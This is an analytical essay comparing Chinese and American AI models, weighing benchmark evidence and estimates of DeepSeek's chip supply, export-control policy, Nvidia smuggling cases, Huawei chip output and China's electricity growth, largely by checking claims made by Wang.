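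CAISI's method comes from the scoring of school exams. It assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)). It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI gave equal weight to five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Every 200 points on its scale triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about twelve times DeepSeek's.

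The gap varied widely by field. In mathematics, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96–97% on three tests, about level with GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished test of translating software from one programming language to another, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. In cybersecurity, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%.

On the tests DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro matched American models that were two months old, but on CAISI's tests it matched GPT-5, which had been released eight months earlier. CAISI's results call for some caution because it is part of the US government, which wants to win this competition. However, CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score to check that it was running the model properly.

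| Estimate | Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg (Porat) | US and Chinese models, no stated method | January 2025 | Over 12 months |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best US models | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models | From January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | April 2026 | About 8 months |
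| yaroslavvb | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the first closed model with its score | 2026 | 2.2 months |
| Graylin | US and Chinese frontier models | 2026 | 2–3 months |

The last two estimates support the view that the gap had almost closed by 2026. Yet yaroslavvb and CAISI measured the same model, and CAISI's estimate of the lag is almost four times as long. yaroslavvb's uses a single overall score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. CAISI's includes tests that developers could not have seen, which makes it the better guide to ability on unfamiliar problems, but its equal weighting gives a lot of influence to fields where DeepSeek was weak.

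Chinese models continued to gain on American ones in 2026, and by July they led among open-weight models but still trailed the best American models. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) scored the best open-weight models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, at 54 on its index, six points behind GPT-5.5. In July, Kimi K3 ranked third on the same index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot also published results on 35 benchmarks it had chosen itself, and Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

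### What the tests miss

Benchmarks normally cover only models that outsiders can use. Wang's January 2025 comparison therefore left out o3, and the practice will tend to understate the American position whenever US companies hold back their strongest systems. Chinese companies may hold models back too, as Wang warned on ChinaTalk. Graylin thinks such hidden leads are brief. He points to Anthropic's Mythos, which attracted attention in 2026 for its skill at cybersecurity, and argues that GPT-5.5, a model anyone could use, soon matched it.

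Test scores also don't show how a developer achieved them. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If Chinese companies rely on distillation, their models are still as capable as the tests indicate, but the companies might fall further behind if they lost access to American models. That reliance would also help explain why they have followed closely without taking the lead. Graylin doubts that distillation accounts for most Chinese progress, because researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers and most labs everywhere use the technique. The publication share is good evidence of Chinese research strength, but it doesn't show how much any particular model owes to American ones. American developers borrow from Chinese ones too, as Cursor did when it built a coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

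Real work is harder to score than an exam, and price matters more. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. Xinhua's *China's AI chip firms lead 2025 top 50 ranking* (2026) cites figures from one platform on which Chinese open models' share of use rose from 1.2% at the end of 2024 to nearly 30% at times. These figures don't cover the whole market, and heavy use of a cheap model doesn't show that it is the most capable. But a model eight months behind the frontier may be good enough for a company's routine work.

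## Chips, export controls and electricity

By January 2025 Chinese models were close to American ones, even though US rules barred Chinese developers from buying the best chips. At Davos that month, Wang explained this by saying that Chinese labs had more of those chips than people thought. He said DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s but could not discuss them because having them violated the export controls. According to GoTranscript, he introduced the figure as "my understanding" and named no source.

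Wang claimed that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips, that they were H100s, and that the company had obtained them illegally. The evidence differs for each claim.

### How many chips, and which kind

The H100 was the standard chip of Nvidia's Hopper generation. After the United States barred it from China in October 2022, Nvidia designed the H800, which calculates just as fast but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. A year later the United States barred the H800 too, and Nvidia replaced it with the much slower H20.

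Eight days after Wang's interview, *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), by the chip research company SemiAnalysis, estimated DeepSeek's supply at around 50,000 Hopper chips, but added that this was "not the same as 50,000 H100, as some have claimed". heise online's *DeepSeek* gives SemiAnalysis's full breakdown, which includes 10,000 older A100s, and suggests that Wang may have misunderstood the Hopper total.

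| Chip | SemiAnalysis estimate | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, bought them in 2021, before the controls |
| H800 | 10,000 | Nvidia could sell them to China until October 2023 |
| H100 | 10,000 | Barred from China since October 2022; SemiAnalysis traces them to the grey market |
| H20 | 30,000 | Nvidia could still sell them to China when Wang spoke |

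An H20 has about 15% of an H100's raw computing speed, so the 50,000 Hopper chips in the table would match only about 25,000 H100s.

Patel and colleagues presented their figures as what they believed, and they counted chips that DeepSeek shared with High-Flyer. They wrote that DeepSeek had more H20s on order, so some of the 30,000 may not have arrived by January. If Wang's "understanding" came from SemiAnalysis or the same industry talk, the two matching totals are only one piece of evidence.

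### What DeepSeek's training runs used

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained V3 on far fewer chips, 2,048 H800s. Pre-training took 180,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) per trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads. That made 2.664 million GPU-hours for 14.8 trillion tokens. Later stages added 124,000, for a total of 2.788 million, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour.

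These numbers are believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts about 2.5 million GPU-hours from V3's size and training data alone. But V3 was unusually efficient. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s to train a Llama model that performed no better.

But the cost of a training run is weak evidence of how many chips a company has. The same 2.788 million GPU-hours could come from 2,048 chips running for 57 days or from 50,000 chips running for a little over two. DeepSeek disclosed the size of the V3 cluster, but a company with 50,000 chips could have used 4% of them for V3 and the rest for experiments, customers' requests and other models. The $5.576 million is also an estimate of what it would cost to rent the chips for a single successful run, and it excludes earlier experiments, salaries and the price of the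 hardware. Patel and colleagues put the cost of DeepSeek's servers at about $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times as much.

In September 2025 DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at $294,000. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, a Reuters story, reports that R1 trained for 80 hours on 512 H800s. At $2 an hour per chip that would cost only about $82,000, so the $294,000 must cover other work. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* points out that the figure excludes the roughly $6 million spent on the base model. DeepSeek also acknowledged for the first time, in its September publication, that it owned A100s and had used them to prepare for R1, so its headline figures had never described all of its hardware.

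### Whether DeepSeek obtained chips illegally

US officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s, procured after the controls began. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Neither published proof. The officials were responsible for the controls and Nvidia wanted to keep selling to China, so both had interests to protect. According to a Republican committee chairman, Nvidia's records show that the company helped DeepSeek get more out of its H800s (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Worked to 'Co-Design' DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says*, 2026). Those records concern the chips behind R1, so they can't rule out a separate stock of H100s.

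The best physical evidence is in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, from November 2026. Training begins from random numbers whose pattern depends on the chip that generates them. Traces of that pattern survive in the finished model, so researchers can test which hardware reproduces it. The method correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their chips. It identifies V3's hardware as Hopper but cannot distinguish an H800 from an H100, which is the point in dispute.

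The same method matches DeepSeek's V4 models, released in April 2026, to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper. Nvidia needs a US licence to export them to China, and nobody has reported one. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* had already covered allegations of smuggling. In Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), a senior US official said the Blackwells were probably in Inner Mongolia, but would not say how the US government knew or how DeepSeek got them. The fingerprint can't show where the chips were, and DeepSeek could have rented them in another country, which may have been legal.

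Smuggling took place on a large scale. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four US cases since November 2025, with 11 people charged and about $974 million in chips, servers and payments. In each case, a front company bought the hardware, false paperwork hid the real buyer, and a broker in Southeast Asia sent the hardware on. One Florida company that called itself an estate agent exported 400 A100s through Malaysia and Thailand.

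These cases make it more plausible that DeepSeek obtained restricted chips, but they don't establish how many H100s it had in January 2025. Wang's total is close to the best estimate for all Hopper chips, but about five times too high for H100s alone. Public evidence doesn't settle whether DeepSeek broke the law to get its H100s.

### The rules after January 2025

In the same interview, Wang forecast that the controls "that we have in place" would limit Chinese labs. The controls soon changed. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which stopped sales. In July it said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from those sales. Chinese officials then raised security concerns about the H20 and pressed companies not to buy it.

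Washington went further in December 2025, when President Trump allowed sales of the H200, a Hopper chip with more memory than the H100. The government would take 25% of the revenue, according to *DeepSeek Accused of Using Smuggled NVIDIA Chips*. Blackwell chips stayed under the ban. On 13 January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing H200 licence applications case by case (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). The rule in the Federal Register required an independent laboratory to test every shipment before it left the United States. Buyers also had to screen remote users.

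Few Nvidia H200 chips reached China, although the head of BIS pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. In July 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible. Beijing was also holding the chips back, and let the first H200s in only that August, for ByteDance and Tencent, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). The US licences were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China.

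Chips outside China were a weak point in the controls. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation on chip exports worldwide. Quartz (2026) reported that this raised the question of whether Chinese companies' subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia had been buying Blackwells without licences. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that such subsidiaries needed licences. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces that requirement to 2023, so in the government's view it had applied throughout.

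Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centres abroad. On 16 November 2026 BIS moved to restrict this too. Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that overseas data centres serving Chinese companies would have to identify their users, and that chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil would need additional licences. A day later Nvidia's acting chief executive said the company would stop selling H200s in China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The headline of Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) indicates that this was Nvidia's own decision.

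### How far the controls limited Chinese labs

In 2024, before DeepSeek released V3, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen, told a Beijing conference that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while American labs could put far more into research. Developers have a reason to stress shortages, because shortages make their results look more impressive.

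Evidence from the published models themselves is harder to dismiss. Unemployment Labs found that in November 2026 the newest models whose training chips it could identify from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun were still trained on Hopper chips, a generation behind Blackwell. The labs that had moved to Blackwell appear to have trained on modest numbers of chips. Unemployment Labs estimated 2,000–2,500 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 2,000–3,000 for Kimi K3, assuming that each run lasted two to three months.

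Wang made the modest forecast that export controls would limit Chinese labs, and he was right, though the labs could still train models close to the American frontier. It is less certain how much of their chip shortage the controls caused, because the Chinese government turned away chips that the United States was willing to sell.

In January 2025 Wang stressed the chips he said DeepSeek was hiding. At CSIS in May he stressed how few chips Chinese labs had, and concluded that the country with the most compute would not necessarily win. Both could be true, since DeepSeek could have more chips than outsiders assumed and still far fewer than OpenAI. V3's efficiency supports the later view. That view also suited Scale's data business, because Wang said data partly made up for the shortage of chips. DeepSeek's published figures don't isolate the effect of data.

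### Huawei's chips

China's main alternative to Nvidia is Huawei, which makes the Ascend AI chips. In June 2024 Wang told ChinaTalk that Huawei was making about 100,000 chips a quarter and Nvidia about a million. Later estimates are close to both numbers, so the claim holds up as a rough comparison. SemiAnalysis estimated Huawei's 2024 output at about 500,000 chips, and the research company TechInsights counted nearly 3.8 million Nvidia data-centre chips in 2023.

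Wang also said that Huawei's 910B was "about 80% as good" as Nvidia's chips, without saying which Nvidia chip he meant. The 910B's rated speed is similar to that of the A100, from 2020, but only about a third of the H100's. If the Nvidia chips were H100s, which Nvidia was selling in 2024, his ten-to-one ratio would be roughly 30 to one in computing power.

The head of BIS told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the 910C, in 2026. The middle column of the table is based on Nvidia making a million chips a quarter, which understates Nvidia's lead because its output has since grown. The last column uses projections published in December 2025 by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, which expected Huawei to produce 5% as much computing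 power as Nvidia in 2025 and 4% in 2026.

| Year | Nvidia chips per Huawei chip | Nvidia computing power compared with Huawei's |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | 10 | About 30 times |
| 2025 | 5 to 20 | About 20 times |
| 2026 (projected) | About 7 | About 25 times |

On the highest estimate for 2025, the ratio of chip counts was approaching Wang's three-to-one warning level, but the ratio of computing power was nowhere near it. Chip counts are a poor warning measure because they give a Huawei chip the same weight as a much faster Nvidia one. The computing-power figures also bear out Wang's April 2025 rating of the United States as ahead on compute.

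Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. At CSIS, Wang cited a SemiAnalysis study of Huawei's new system, the CloudMatrix 384, and said the system had about twice the computing power of the leading Nvidia system but used five times the electricity. SemiAnalysis's figures were about 1.7 times the computing power and four times the electricity. Wang described the trade-off correctly but overstated both numbers.

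He called this "almost a perfect trade" for China, which can add power stations quickly. But Huawei's system uses 384 chips to Nvidia's 72, and each Huawei chip contributes less than a third as much computing power. For a country short of advanced chips, needing more of them is a bigger problem than needing more electricity.

### Electricity

Wang told ChinaTalk that over the previous decade China had added as much energy to its grid as the entire US grid supplies. Official statistics support the claim. China's annual electricity generation rose from about 5.4 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2013 to 9.5 trillion in 2023. That increase of about 4.1 trillion nearly equals the 4.2 trillion or so that the United States generated in 2023. The power station capacity China added was well over the US total.

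At CSIS, Wang attributed China's growth in electricity supply "in large part" to keeping coal plants open. That explains little of the recent increase in capacity, most of which has been solar and wind. He was right that American generation had stayed roughly flat.

In 2024 Wang said that "the real bottleneck in the medium timeframe is power rather than the actual chips". This was true of parts of the American industry, but in China chips were still the scarcer input through 2026. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked data centres with power ready for them. Chinese companies, by contrast, waited months for small deliveries of H200s, trained on old Hopper chips and looked for computing power in Malaysia, where US prosecutors were also tracing smuggled servers.
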